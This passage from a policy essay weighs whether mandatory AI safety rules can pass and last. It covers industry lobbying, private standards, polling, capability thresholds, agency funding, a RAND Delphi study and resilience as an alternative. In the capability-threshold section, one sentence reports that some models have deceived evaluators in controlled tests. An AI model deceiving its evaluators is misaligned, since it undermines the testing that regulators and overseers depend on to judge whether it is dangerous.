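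R Street thinks large developers have both a motive and the means to use preventive rules to keep competitors out. Competition has cut the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, by about 80% since 2023. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and another ten are close behind. The largest companies understand their models better than legislators do and already employ lobbyists. Some of the firms that a rule would keep out don't exist yet, so they cannot object.

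Callander also warns that companies that enter a market early gain political influence early, and they can use it to lobby for standards that suit their own technology. New companies may then copy the leaders' approach to avoid trouble, and approaches that might have worked better go untried.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI bills favor leading companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests they didn't expect it mainly to hurt smaller competitors. But the companies that welcomed the later, weaker laws already did much of what those laws required. Legislators can test a company's support for a rule by asking what the rule would require it to change. Exempting small developers and specifying results instead of methods would limit any advantage the rules give leading companies.

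R Street would rather let private bodies set and enforce standards, with insurers and certifiers competing for users' trust. This could work for faults that harm a model's own users, who can switch to a safer product. It offers less protection to people harmed by a model they don't use, because they cannot switch. R Street gives credit-rating agencies as an example of private oversight, but before 2008 those agencies were paid by the sellers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many that later failed.

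Opponents of data centres are another possible source of support. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included guardrails on AI, only 38% chose the ban. Some opponents might accept AI rules in place of a ban, but the guardrails included job protections such as retraining, and those may have been what appealed to them.

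A coalition for AI rules could include both parties. In the same survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found only modest differences between left and right over whether governments or companies should be in charge. But few voters have had to choose between an AI rule and their party, and Republican support could fall if the issue became closely identified with Democrats.

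### Rules that take effect and last

An accident may hold the public's attention for only a few weeks, so supporters do better if they have a bill ready, as Kefauver did in 1962. A bill drafted beforehand can also cover more than the latest accident. But having a draft ready does not guarantee that it will become law. The Cybersecurity Act did not pass even after the attacks of autumn 2012.

A law could also impose duties only when a model reached a measured level of capability. For example, a developer might need outside approval to release a model if tests showed it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Friedman points out that a threshold based on a model's size soon misses smaller models that become just as dangerous. A capability threshold avoids that problem, and it lets people who disagree about the danger settle on what evidence would prove it.

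Capability triggers weaken the fourth link, because a firm that never expects its AI to reach the capability threshold has less reason to block the rule. In the worked example, blocking the rule is worth $40m a year to each firm. If firms saw only a 10% chance that the rule would apply to them in any given year, blocking it would be worth $4m a year, and one firm would need five years instead of six months to recover the cost of a $20m lobbying campaign.

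The difficulty comes when a model reaches the threshold, because the firm again has $40m a year at stake and the industry may by then have more political power. Developers that run their own tests could choose easy ones, and the AI Policy Institute notes that some models have deceived evaluators in controlled tests. An outside tester would need access to the model and the authority to declare that the duty applies.

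Preventive rules also need money for enforcement, and the supermajority protection that Callander counts on doesn't always extend to that money. Congress arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its funding from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on the yearly budget. But in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, in a bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

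A levy on developers could also fund the agency, but it could make the agency dependent on them, as fees made steamboat inspectors dependent on boat owners after 1838. Legislators could reduce that danger by fixing the levy in advance and requiring developers to pay it whether or not they pass inspection.

Small changes that few voters notice can weaken even a well-funded rule, as happened to bank rules after 2010. AI rules might gain defenders in the industry, as the clearing of swaps did, if developers invested in testing and wanted their rivals to bear the same expense. But a safety rule can come to protect established companies in this way, so the support that preserves it may also make it harder to improve.

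### Whether to seek mandatory rules

Some specialists doubt that mandatory rules are the best goal. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which RAND asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of measure. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgments over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what others think. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI as the least promising.

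The experts considered whether each measure was feasible as well as desirable, and they became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. A measure that the industry can block may therefore score badly even if it would work well, so the ranking is partly a judgment about politics. If so, the ranking supports the claim about industry opposition more than it counts against mandatory rules.

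The exercise took place in January and February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before the accidents of 2026. Illinois has since made annual audits compulsory, which suggests the experts were too pessimistic about at least one state. Romanosky and colleagues recommend measures that don't need the federal government, such as state laws and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous faults.

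Another objection to mandatory rules, apart from politics, is that regulators may choose badly because developers know more than they do and the technology changes faster than the rules. R Street adds that one set of rules is likely to fit some models poorly because models differ widely in design and use. The TSA corrected a mistake of this kind in its pipeline rules within a year, but it didn't need a new law to do so. Legislators can prepare for errors by letting an agency revise technical details, although this also lets a later administration weaken the rules.

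Other critics would spend the effort on resilience, which Wildavsky preferred for unknown dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user plans to sell something or steal a password. Email filters and better-protected accounts can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society depend on a few systems that might all fail in the same way.

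Fewer firms have a strong reason to block resilience measures, because taxpayers would bear much of the cost. Companies that sell security software or medical supplies would probably lobby for these measures, as builders do for levees. But resilience faces the same problem as flood defences, which most people approve of but few reward with their votes.

How far resilience can replace a preventive rule depends on how much damage resilience avoids. In the worked example, the rule costs $300m a year and prevents an expected loss of $1bn. If better defences halved the damage from an accident, the rule would still prevent $500m of expected loss and be worth its cost, but it would not be if they reduced the damage by more than 70%. Stronger hospitals and computer networks could help after many kinds of attack, including those using AI systems from countries where American law does not apply, but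 would help little after a catastrophe that destroyed the institutions needed for recovery.
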